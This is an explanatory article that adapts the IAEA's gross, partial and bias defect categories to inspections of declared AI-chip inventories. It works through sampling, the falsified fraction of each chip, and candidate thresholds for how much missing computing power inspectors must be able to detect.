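# Gross, partial and bias defects in declared inventories of AI accelerators

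## Declared inventories, AI accelerators and the three levels of defect

A declared inventory is a list that an owner or a state gives to inspectors, stating what it holds and where. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, has for decades compared such lists with what its inspectors find on site. It classifies falsified items as gross, partial or bias defects, depending on how much of the declared material is missing. Researchers have since proposed similar inspections for AI accelerators, or AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Little published work applies the three defect levels to chips, so using them there rests largely on analogy with nuclear material.

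Inspectors can rarely check every item in a declared inventory. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators in several data centers. To examine one chip thoroughly, an inspector has to find it, read its identifiers and perhaps run a test program on it, which interrupts the owner's work. Doing this for all 100,000 chips is impractical, so the inspector draws a random sample and has to decide how many chips to include and how to examine each one.

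Both decisions depend on what the inspector is trying to catch. Suppose the inspector wants a 90 percent chance of detecting that computing power equal to 1,000 H100s is missing from the stock. The owner might have sold 1,000 chips and left them on the list, replaced a larger number with weaker models, or declared every chip to be 1 percent faster than it is. Checking that the chips are in their servers could expose the sale, but not the overstated speed.

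### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the amount of material in the operator's records and the amount the agency measures. For example, a drum recorded as holding 100 kg of uranium oxide has a gross defect if it is empty or full of sand, because someone has falsified it as far as possible and all or most of the declared material is missing. It has a partial defect if it holds 50 kg, because some fraction of the declared amount is still present. If it holds 99 kg, it has a bias defect, a slight falsification in which only a small fraction is missing.

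The words "statistically significant" matter most for the drum that is 1 kg short, because a scale that is often off by 2 kg cannot show that 1 kg is missing. Inspectors therefore set a threshold in advance and count a difference as a defect only if it is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm small, and gives 1 percent as an example.

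The definitions contain no percentages, and they overlap at the edges. A drum with 10 kg left in it has a gross defect because most of its contents are gone, but also a partial defect because some remain. An older IAEA statistical manual for inspectors (1982) offers a more practical division into large, medium and small defects, with boundaries that depend on the instruments. A large defect is one that a quick test will catch. For example, an inspector can tip a container to feel its weight, and the manual's working assumption is that the inspector will notice if it holds less than half its recorded amount. For quick tests that produce a reading, the manual's rule of thumb is that inspectors can count on catching only shortfalls larger than four times the relative standard deviation of the measurement error. An instrument with a relative standard deviation of 5 percent would then catch shortfalls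 above 20 percent.

A quick test misses a medium defect, but a careful measurement of the same item detects it. Small defects may run through a whole group of items, and inspectors look for them by combining the differences between declared and measured values across many items. A drum that is 30 percent short is therefore a medium defect to an inspector who can only tip it, but a large one to an inspector with an instrument accurate to within 5 percent.

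An operator choosing a level of defect must weigh the risk that an inspector samples a falsified item against the risk that the inspector then detects the defect. To collect 1,000 kg from drums of 100 kg each, an operator could empty 10 drums, half-empty 20, or take 1 kg from each of 1,000. A random sample from a large store could easily miss ten empty drums, but anyone who opens one will see that it is empty. If 1,000 drums are each slightly short, almost any sample will include some, but the inspector's measurements may not detect the shortfall. The IAEA manual starts by assuming that a diverter prefers to falsify as few items as possible, each by as much as possible. It then adds finer measurements because diverters could exploit an inspection plan built only on that assumption by using subtler methods.

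Unlike uranium oxide, chips come in whole units, which makes them easier to account for. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between facilities that handle material in bulk and those that handle discrete items, such as complete fuel assemblies. In a bulk plant, the books and the physical stock never agree exactly, because of measurement uncertainty and the way the plant processes its material. In an item facility, the difference should be zero, and any discrepancy indicates a problem, even if it is only a bookkeeping mistake. By analogy, a count of accelerators should be exact, but a measurement of their speed will not be.

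All three levels of defect apply to declared items. If an owner never declared a drum or a chip, there is no declared value to check it against, and no sample from the list can reveal it. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an early nuclear inspection system, designed with a focus on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Finding undeclared stock requires other methods, such as intelligence tips and satellite images.

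### Strata, tests and probabilities

Before drawing a sample, inspectors divide the list into strata so that each sample represents the group it comes from. A sample drawn only from the large containers in a mixed store reveals little about the small ones. The IAEA uses "stratum" to mean a group of items with similar physical and chemical characteristics whose declared values are based on the same accounting method. Fresh fuel and spent fuel, for example, are separate strata. For AI chips, the obvious stratum is all the accelerators of one model in one physical form.

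Inspectors apply either an attributes test or a variables test to a sampled item. An attributes test answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a seal shows signs of tampering or whether a drum emits radiation in the expected range. A variables test yields a number on a continuous scale, such as a weight, which the inspector compares with the declared number, allowing for measurement error. The type of test depends on how the inspector uses the result, so even a very accurate instrument can serve for an attributes test. If an inspector weighs a drum to the gram but records only "at least 95 kg" or "less than 95 kg", the IAEA calls that a variables test in attribute mode. For a chip, checking whether a serial number matches the list would be an attributes test, and timing a standard calculation would be a variables test.

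Three probabilities describe how well such a scheme works. The selection probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one falsified item. The identification probability is the chance that the test recognizes a falsified item. The detection probability is the chance that the inspector both draws a falsified item and recognizes it. If one of ten drums is falsified and an inspector picks five at random, the selection probability is 50 percent. If the test recognizes a falsified drum 80 percent of the time, the detection probability is 40 percent. Better instruments can raise that figure to at most 50 percent. To raise it further, the inspector has to test more drums.

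The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which it labels low, medium and high. The 90 percent in the H100 example is therefore the IAEA's "high" level. The agency warns that a plan designed for 90 percent may achieve less in practice, because the sample size alone does not guarantee that the tests will detect a defect in a sampled item.

Inspectors also need to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. The IAEA's benchmark is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which some critics consider too high. AI has no agreed equivalent, so the 1,000 H100s in the example are an assumed "significant compute quantity".

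To apply the IAEA's basic sample-size formula, inspectors first work out the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to the amount they want to detect. They then choose how many items to check based on that number, the size of the stratum, and the chance of missing the falsification that they are willing to accept. The fewer falsified items a cheat needs, the more items inspectors must check. The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible, so that inspectors detect any falsified item they draw. When the error is not negligible, the agency divides the sample among several methods, some for gross defects and others for partial and bias defects.

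### Chips, modules, servers and racks

An accelerator such as the H100 is a piece of silicon a few centimeters across, packaged with stacks of fast memory. For large data centers, NVIDIA sells it as a module, with the package mounted on a small circuit board that plugs into a larger board inside a server. A standard H100 server holds eight modules, along with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. The later Blackwell generation is also sold in complete racks such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 accelerators, four to a tray.

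An inventory could count any of these units, and the choice affects what an inspector will find. If someone removes one of the eight modules from an H100 server, a list that counts only servers will still look right. The missing module is a partial defect if the item is the server, but a gross defect if the item is the accelerator. Counting accelerators makes the levels of defect easier to tell apart, though an inspector may find it convenient to pick servers first and then accelerators within them. Nuclear inspectors have a comparable two-stage procedure for fuel assemblies stored in baskets.

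The maker gives each accelerator a serial number, which appears on a label and which software can usually read from the running chip. A modern accelerator also contains its own secret cryptographic key. In attestation, the chip uses that key to answer a challenge, and the answer shows which chip it is without revealing the key. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that serial numbers may be forgeable and suggest using them as a first screen, with attestation as confirmation. Attestation is the stronger check, but it takes more time and works only when the chip is powered on.

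A chip's computing power depends mainly on its arithmetic speed, its memory and its links to other chips, and identifying the chip is not enough to establish it. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations the chip can carry out per second. An H100 module can carry out about a thousand trillion at 16-bit precision, the number format common in AI training. Memory capacity, 80 gigabytes on the module, matters, and so does bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, because a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. The links matter because large models run on many accelerators at once, which constantly exchange results. Even the name "H100" does not fully specify some of these features, because NVIDIA has also sold the H100 as a plug-in card with lower arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth than the module. A careful inventory would therefore put cards and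 modules in separate strata.

Analysts add up a mixed stock of chips by expressing their computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the computing power of an H100 counts as half of one. The conversion depends on which feature the analyst measures, and two chips with the same arithmetic speed may differ greatly in memory.

### Who declares a stock of chips, and to whom

The main declarations today come from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of advanced chips, and exporters tell it how many chips they are shipping and to whom. For some sales to China and Macau, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires applicants who want a case-by-case review to state the chips' arithmetic performance, memory bandwidth and capacity, interconnect bandwidth and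 peak power consumption. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' technical capabilities before each shipment, and it may test a representative sample it chooses instead of every chip.

That is already a form of sampling against a declaration. The laboratory checks that performance is at or below the declared figures, because the concern is that an exporter will ship something too powerful, whereas an inventory inspector looking for missing computing power must check that the chips are at least as powerful as the list claims.

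Export records are a poor substitute for an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today, and that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. They name one exception, a small class of approved data centers with "validated end-user" status, which can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS requires these data centers to report twice a year, listing the eligible items they currently hold and when they received them.

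The legal basis has been unsettled. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, BIS amended that section of its regulations in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) still treat the half-yearly reports as mandatory. They propose that BIS extend inventory record-keeping to other chip owners and set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners from which to draw random samples.

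More chips are coming under the licensing system. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report sales to them.

An international treaty would put states, or companies under their authority, in the position nuclear operators are in now, but so far such treaties have only been proposed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require the parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters, and the operators to declare what work the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)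 contains a plan to follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, checking where each chip is and who owns it. This plan is meant to show that large numbers of chips have not ended up in secret clusters, which checking declared sites alone could not show.

States might be reluctant to reveal where their data centers are. Baker thinks the nuclear record gives some reason for optimism, since nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

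*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) contains the proposal closest to a nuclear inventory. It is modeled on the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemizes its material by type, quantity, form and location. An AI developer or data center operator would file a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound in concept but its feasibility low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such a report.

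## What counts as a falsified item in a stock of AI chips

Even with a hardware list like the one Krawec proposes, inspectors need a rule for deciding whether an entry is false, and by how much. The rule used in nuclear inspections compares amounts of material, and it needs some adjustment to work for chips.

### The falsified fraction

An H100 with a burnt-out circuit weighs as much as a working one, so an inspector can't tell them apart by weighing them. Computing power is the quantity that matters, and the declared inventory has to state it for each chip, or at least give a model name that inspectors can use to look it up.

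This has some precedent in nuclear practice, where the IAEA also uses measures other than total mass. For enriched uranium, operators report both the total weight and the weight of the fissile isotopes, chiefly uranium-235. The IAEA also uses a unit called the effective kilogram to put different materials on one scale. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment.

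Suppose a drum should hold 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent, but someone has swapped the contents for 100 kg of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. The drum still weighs the right amount, but it holds only 0.7 kg of the declared 4 kg of uranium-235, so more than 80 percent is missing. In effective kilograms, the contents fall from 0.16 to 0.01, a 94 percent shortfall.

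H100-equivalents can serve as a common unit for different chips, as effective kilograms do for uranium and plutonium. The conversion depends on which feature is measured, so the inspector and the owner have to agree on the feature beforehand. Otherwise, the owner can later choose the one that makes the shortfall look smallest. A cautious inspector might instead calculate the shortfall in each important feature and use the largest.

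Once the measure is settled, the falsified fraction, r, is the share of an item's declared quantity that is false:

r = (declared computing power − actual computing power) / declared computing power

IAEA inspectors use a ratio of the same form, with their own measurement in place of the actual value. Burr (2016) describes a test that raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds about three standard deviations of the combined measurement error. (Burr uses r for the number of falsified items.) Strictly, the divisor should be the true amount, but that is unknown, so inspectors use the operator's figure, which is usually more accurate than their own. The divisor is simpler for chips because every H100 module has the same rated speed.

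An empty slot has r = 1. A substitute chip with 60 percent of an H100's computing power has r = 0.4, and a genuine H100 running 1 percent below its declared speed has r = 0.01. In the example of 100,000 declared H100s, a shortfall equal to 1,000 H100s would take 1,000 empty slots, 2,500 of those substitutes, or a 1 percent shortfall in every chip.

### Amount missing and method of cheating

A missing chip is a gross defect, because r is always 1 for an empty slot, and a chip that falls 1 percent short is a bias defect. A substituted chip isn't always a partial defect, because its r can have almost any value. If an old graphics card with 5 percent of an H100's computing power replaces an H100, r is 0.95, which is nearly as bad as an empty slot.

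The IAEA's definitions support grading by amount, because they refer only to how much is missing. The agency lists methods of concealment separately, and one of them is to replace missing fuel with dummy assemblies. A dummy is a substitute, but it is also a gross defect because it contains no uranium. A similar case has been alleged with AI chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 US indictment describes non-working replica servers with false serial-number stickers, staged for inspectors in place of smuggled ones.

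At the other extreme, an owner might replace an H100 with a different model that is 98 percent as powerful. Measured by amount, this is a bias defect, with r at 0.02. But the IAEA's older statistical manual defines a large defect as one that a quick test will catch, so the swap could count as large because checking the chip's identity would expose it at once. The two ways of grading usually agree for uranium, since a nearly empty drum is easier to catch than a nearly full one. They can disagree for chips, because chips have individual identities that can make even a tiny shortfall easy to find. Inspectors therefore need to consider both r, which determines how many items an owner must falsify, and the method of falsification, which determines which check will work.

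The falsified fraction measures the shortfall at the declared site, which may be less than what the owner gains elsewhere by substituting weaker chips. Suppose the owner replaces 1,000 H100s with chips that are 60 percent as powerful. The declared stock is short by only 400 H100-equivalents, but the owner now has 1,000 H100s to use in secret. The worked example targets a shortfall of 1,000 H100-equivalents in the declared stock, which takes 2,500 such swaps. An inspector concerned mainly about a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s should plan for 1,000 swaps instead, and would have to check more chips.

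Broken chips are harder to classify than replicas. A genuine H100 that no longer works has no computing power, so if the list shows it as a working chip, r is 1, even though nothing has been removed from the building. A replica suggests that a working H100 is somewhere else, but a broken H100 may simply have failed. The simplest remedy is for the list to include each chip's condition, so that the owner declares a broken chip as having zero computing power and the entry is true.

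Nuclear accounting similarly has separate codes for measured discards (material the operator has measured and disposed of in a way that rules out further nuclear use) and for other losses, such as accidents and theft. An operator can also use these categories to hide diversion. The IAEA lists overstated discards as an example of falsified records, and a chip owner could likewise sell a working H100 and report it as scrap. Keeping a working chip but declaring it broken would be a different kind of lie, because the site would have more computing power than the list shows.

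### Chips, servers and racks as items

The value of r also depends on what inspectors count as one item. For the module missing from an eight-module server, r is 1 if the item is the module and 0.125 if the item is the server. If the item is a 72-accelerator rack and one accelerator is missing, r is 0.014, which makes the theft a bias defect. The IAEA's definitions allow for this because they apply the three levels to "an item or a batch", and a batch can consist of several items.

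An owner could exploit a poor choice of item. The 100,000 H100s in the example would fill 12,500 servers. To get 1,000 modules, the owner could take 125 whole servers or remove one module from each of 1,000 servers. Inspectors who only count servers might notice missing servers but would never notice missing modules. Inspectors who count the modules inside each server they sample would be more likely to detect the single-module removals than the missing servers, because the removals affect 8 percent of the servers instead of 1 percent.

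Some entries in Krawec's proposed list overlap. An H100's high-bandwidth memory is inside its package, and the accelerators are part of the server, so one stolen server would show up as a missing board, eight missing chips and a quantity of missing memory. When adding up computing power, it is safer to count only accelerators and use the other entries as cross-checks.

Accelerators of one model also fit the IAEA's usual sample-size formula better than nuclear items do. The formula treats all the items in a stratum as equal, which Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out is generally untrue to some extent. Nuclear items differ because of variation in manufacturing. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who empties as few items as possible, in which case the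 number needed to reach a significant quantity depends on chance. If inspectors go by the maker's rating, every H100 module has the same declared value and this problem largely disappears.

The problem returns if inspectors put different chip models in the same stratum. Suppose half the chips in a stratum are H100s and the other half each have one-fifth of an H100's computing power. The average is 0.6 H100-equivalents per chip, so the formula implies that an owner would have to remove 1,667 chips to divert 1,000 H100-equivalents. But an owner who wanted to remove as few chips as possible would take only H100s, and would need just 1,000. The inspectors would have planned for too many falsified items and drawn too small a sample.

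### Deficits and surpluses

The cases so far are deficits, in which the stock contains less than the owner declared. An owner may also have reason to declare too little. If an agreement limited the computing power at a site, for example, the owner might list H100s as a weaker model, and the site would then have a surplus.

The formula for r makes little sense when a chip is more powerful than declared. If the list shows a chip with 40 percent of an H100's computing power and the inspector finds an H100, the result is −1.5, which cannot be a share. The nuclear levels of defect do not apply either, because nothing is missing. An inspector who tests only for losses would pass the chip. To catch surpluses as well, the inspector needs a two-sided test, which looks for differences in either direction. With this test, a deficit has to be slightly larger to trigger an alarm. If measurement errors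 follow a normal distribution and the inspector accepts false alarms 1 percent of the time, the threshold rises from about 2.3 standard deviations to about 2.6.

Nuclear inspectors do look for surpluses, but they class them separately from defects. In countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA's general aims are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Gross, partial and bias defects fall under diversion, while a surplus of computing power is closer to undeclared production.

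The nearest parallel is probably a uranium enrichment plant that produces above its declared level. Some centrifuge plants declare that they enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, a level suited to reactor fuel. Such a plant could secretly enrich uranium beyond that level even if every drum in its declared stock contained exactly what it should. The IAEA therefore uses limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation and take samples. One purpose is to detect whether the plant has produced a significant quantity of uranium above the declared enrichment. The equivalent for chips would be to test what a chip can do, since its owner might understate its capability rather than exaggerate it.

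Deficits and surpluses can cancel out. If an owner lists 1,000 H100s as a weaker model and 1,000 of the weaker chips as H100s, the declared total computing power is correct, but 2,000 entries are false. The owner might do this to put the stronger chips at a site where the rules allow only weak ones. Comparing totals would not reveal the switch, so inspectors have to check individual entries.

Some violations don't reduce a chip's computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers agreements that rely on control features inside the chips, and suggests testing a few randomly selected chips to confirm that the manufacturer built them to the intended design. A full-speed H100 without a required control feature would break such an agreement, but it would have r = 0, so a scheme that grades only missing computing power would not count it as a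 defect.

The same goes for a genuine H100 running a job that its owner has not declared. The IAEA would call the nuclear equivalent misuse, as when a reactor operator secretly irradiates uranium targets in the reactor to make plutonium and then removes them. All the declared fuel may still be there. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let owners keep running existing AI services but not carry out dangerous training. A chip could match its declared location, serial number and speed while being used for prohibited training. The draft therefore provides for inspectors to rerun declared workloads, which an inventory check could not replace.

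### Indivisible chips and divisible time

One objection to using the nuclear levels for chips is that nobody can remove 40 percent of an accelerator and use it elsewhere, as they could with the material in a drum. If a chip can only be present or missing, every deficit would be a gross defect, and nothing would count as a partial or bias defect.

A reactor operator handles a fuel assembly as one unit, but it consists of many separate rods, and someone could remove a few and leave the rest. Someone could likewise remove some of the modules from a server, as the eight-module example showed. The objection is right that no one can remove part of a single accelerator, but a partial defect is still possible because someone could replace the accelerator with a weaker one. The definition of a defect compares the declared amount with the amount inspectors find, and the substitute could have any fraction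 of the declared computing power.

The objection has more force against bias defects. Taking 1 kg from each of 1,000 drums yields 1,000 kg of uranium, while overstating the speed of 100,000 H100s by 1 percent yields no extra chips. The stock is about 1,000 H100-equivalents short of its declared total, but that computing power never existed, so nobody can be using it in a secret cluster. The false figure may matter for other reasons, such as meeting a contract or making a later removal look smaller, but as a form of diversion it is much less worrying than its nuclear counterpart.

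A chip's time is easier to divide than the chip itself, so secretly using a little of every chip's time is a much closer match for skimming a little from every drum. An owner who does this with all 100,000 chips for 1 percent of the day, a little over 14 minutes, gets as much computing as 1,000 chips running around the clock, and has the whole cluster available during those minutes.

Another objection to it is that utilization describes a chip's activity over a period, not the chip itself. An inspector who finds a chip idle on Tuesday has not learned how busy it was on Monday. The chip can be in its slot and working regardless of how it was used last week.

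This objection is correct about the inventory, and nuclear accounting makes the same separation. A reactor's inventory covers the fuel present at a given moment, while its operating records include how much heat the reactor produced over a given period. Chip owners could likewise file one declaration of the chips they have and another of the work they did with them. An item in the second declaration might be one chip for one week, with a declared amount of work. A stock of 100,000 chips would generate 5.2 million such items a year, and r would be the share of the declared work that never took place.

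Inspectors cannot watch work that has already been done, so they would need logs, meter readings or a rerun of the declared job. They would also have to look for deficits and surpluses that offset each other. Suppose an owner declares 100 hours of permitted work on a chip, does 80, and spends the other 20 on a secret job. A power meter might still show the declared 100 hours of activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a combined check, in which inspectors would test whether declared uses are reproducible and whether they add up to the total expected from sensor readings. Chip-hour accounts are a separate tool from the inventory and have their own measurement errors.

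### Chips that are not on the list

An undeclared chip is not a defect in any listed item, so sampling the list cannot find it. The value of r is also undefined for such a chip, because its declared computing power is zero and the formula divides by that number.

Inspectors can draw entries from the list and look for those chips. To look for unlisted chips inside a declared building, they can also pick racks at random and check whether everything in them is on the list. That would not help with chips in a building they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the problem of accounting for the use of known data centers from that of finding hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

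The hidden stock could be large. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch's survey, which covered only large data centers, found facilities housing 15 percent of the total.

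According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about a tenth of that power. They argue that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips does. If every new chip were tracked from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips already hidden when an agreement began.

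Sampling the declared inventory can still make it harder to supply a secret cluster. If an owner takes 1,000 H100s from the declared stock to build one, that leaves 1,000 empty slots, replicas or substitutes for inspectors to find.

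## How much computing power inspectors must be able to find missing

The significant compute quantity, M, is the amount of missing computing power that inspectors must be able to detect. The worked example assumes an M of 1,000 H100s. Someone has to choose M before inspectors can plan a sample, because detecting 16 missing chips requires examining far more of the stock than detecting 10,000.

The term is modeled on the IAEA's significant quantity, which varies by material. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further.

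No treaty or agency has set how much missing AI computing power inspectors must be able to detect, and Krawec notes that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development either. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and concludes that workable arrangements still need research and testing.

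A draft US export rule would have given a simplified review to shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*. That limit would only have determined how much scrutiny a shipment needed, not how many chips could go missing from a stock before the loss mattered. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

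### Candidates for M

The smallest candidate amount comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", meaning a connected or co-located set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

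The drafters arrived at the limit of 16 H100s partly by working backward from their limits on training. They would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. By their calculation, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but take two years to reach 10^24, which makes banned training on an unmonitored cluster impractically slow. They also wanted a limit that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would have covered smaller clusters, which are harder to find. The drafters think that 100,000 chips are easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that anything below 100 could be quite difficult. They call their numbers best guesses and say the limit may have to fall to 8.

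This limit applies to what an owner may keep unmonitored. It doesn't necessarily require inspectors to notice every loss of that size from a declared stock. A reason to require this is that an owner who took 17 H100s from a declared data center and connected them elsewhere would have an illegal cluster. But it would take a lot of checking. With 100,000 chips on the list, inspectors would have to check about 13 percent of them for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 16 missing.

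A much larger figure comes from export control. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes inspecting a random selection of exported chips to establish with 90 percent confidence that smugglers have not taken 10,000 or more in any six-month period. The paper's reason is that a large training cluster needs many thousands of chips, so inspectors can miss some smuggled chips as long as they detect smuggling on a large scale.

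The same proposal's ideal limit on smuggling is much lower, on the order of tens or hundreds of chips a year. Inspections planned around detecting 10,000 missing chips would rarely reveal a flow that small. A sample that gives inspectors a 90 percent chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips gives them about a 21 percent chance of detecting 1,000 and a 2 percent chance of detecting 100, even if every check works perfectly.

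The target also counts chips regardless of how powerful they are. In 2023 the most common controlled chip was NVIDIA's A100, which has a little under a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, so 10,000 A100s amounted to about 3,150 H100-equivalents. Ten thousand of NVIDIA's newer B200s would amount to about 22,750. Avellar and Grunewald revive the 2023 proposal's inspection idea as random requests to send chips in, but they set no target quantity.

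Another way to choose M is to ask what an owner could do with the missing chips. Suppose the worry is a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's SB 53, a 2025 law, counts a model as a frontier model. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach their rated speed. The share they do reach is their utilization, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would do about 396 trillion useful ones. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 operations per chip, and the run would take about 32,500 H100s. With a full year to work in, about 8,000 would do. In general:

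M = C / (s × u × T)

where C is the number of operations in the run, s is the rated speed of an H100, u is the utilization and T is the time available.

Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb whether the bomb-maker takes a month or ten years, but the number of chips someone needs depends on T, how long they can run the chips before anyone notices. So it makes little sense to choose M without also choosing how often to inspect. The draft treaty would have states update their registers of chips at least every 90 days. If inspectors could count on catching a diversion within 90 days, 32,500 might be a defensible M for this training run, but if a diversion could go unnoticed for a year, they should plan for 8,000.

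The answer also depends on the violator's skill. The treaty's drafters assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. On those assumptions, the 90-day run needs only about 13,000 H100s.

The size of the run is by far the largest uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that only four set a threshold for computing power. One would ban training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. At 40 percent utilization over 90 days, these limits correspond to roughly 325, 3,250 and 325,000 H100s, so experts who agree on the method could still choose values of M that differ by a factor of a thousand.

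Three of the four also set limits on the speed of a cluster. Monitoring or licensing would start at 16 H100s in one, 10^17 operations per second in another and 10^18 in the third. If those are 16-bit operations, 10^17 per second is the speed of about 100 H100s and 10^18 is that of about 1,000.

The worked example's 1,000 is therefore similar to some other figures, although nobody has proposed it as an inspection target. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten also explain that satellites may miss a site of that size because it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, whereas 10,000 H100s need a larger cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. Inventory checks are most valuable for amounts that satellites would miss, which is a good reason to set M below 10,000.

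### From M to a number of chips

To use the IAEA's sample-size formula, inspectors have to convert M into the defect count, D, the smallest number of falsified items that adds up to it:

D = M / (x × r), rounded up

Here x is the declared computing power of one item in H100-equivalents, and r is the fraction of it that is falsified. For a missing H100, x and r are both 1, so D equals M, which is 16, 1,000 or 10,000 chips for the candidates above. The same formula with r at 0.4 gives the 2,500 swaps calculated earlier.

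D is smaller for more powerful chips. NVIDIA's data sheets rate the B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without the shortcut for sparse data that doubles the advertised figure. This is 2.275 times the H100's 989 trillion, so an owner would have to remove 440 B200s (1,000 divided by 2.275, rounded up) to take as much computing power as 1,000 H100s provide.

| M, in H100-equivalents | Where it comes from | Missing H100s | Missing B200s | Equal shortfall in each of 100,000 H100s |
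|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Cluster limit in the draft treaty | 16 | 8 | 0.016% |
| 1,000 | Worked example | 1,000 | 440 | 1% |
| 8,000 | 10^26 operations in a year | 8,000 | 3,517 | 8% |
| 10,000 | CNAS's 2023 target, counted as H100s | 10,000 | 4,396 | 10% |
| 32,500 | 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,500 | 14,286 | 32.5% |

A smaller D makes the inspectors' job harder when it is also a smaller share of the stock. About 44,000 B200s have the same computing power as 100,000 H100s. In a stock of 44,000 B200s, a D of 440 is 1 percent, so a random sample is about as likely to include a missing chip as before. If the owner instead replaces the H100s one for one, the stock is 100,000 B200s, and 440 is only 0.44 percent of it.

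The last column of the table shows the effect of overstating every chip by the same small percentage. With M at 10,000, an owner who overstates every chip by 5 percent is only 5,000 H100-equivalents short, so inspectors could ignore bias defects of that size. With M at 16, an overstatement of 0.016 percent per chip would add up to M, and no practical speed test could detect it. If M is very small, sampling and measurement can therefore detect a shortfall of that size when chips are missing, but not when every chip is slightly slower than declared.

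M should also apply to the combined losses from all sites whose chips a violator could pool. If inspectors allowed each of ten sites to lose just under 1,000 H100s, the owner could collect nearly 10,000. Keeping the diverted chips in separate places hinders a violator less than it used to because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

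### Units of computing power

All of this assumes that inspectors and owners agree on how many H100s another chip is equivalent to. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed, and also states the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), a unit from US export controls. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Many chips do twice as many operations per second when the inputs are half as long, which leaves their TPP unchanged.

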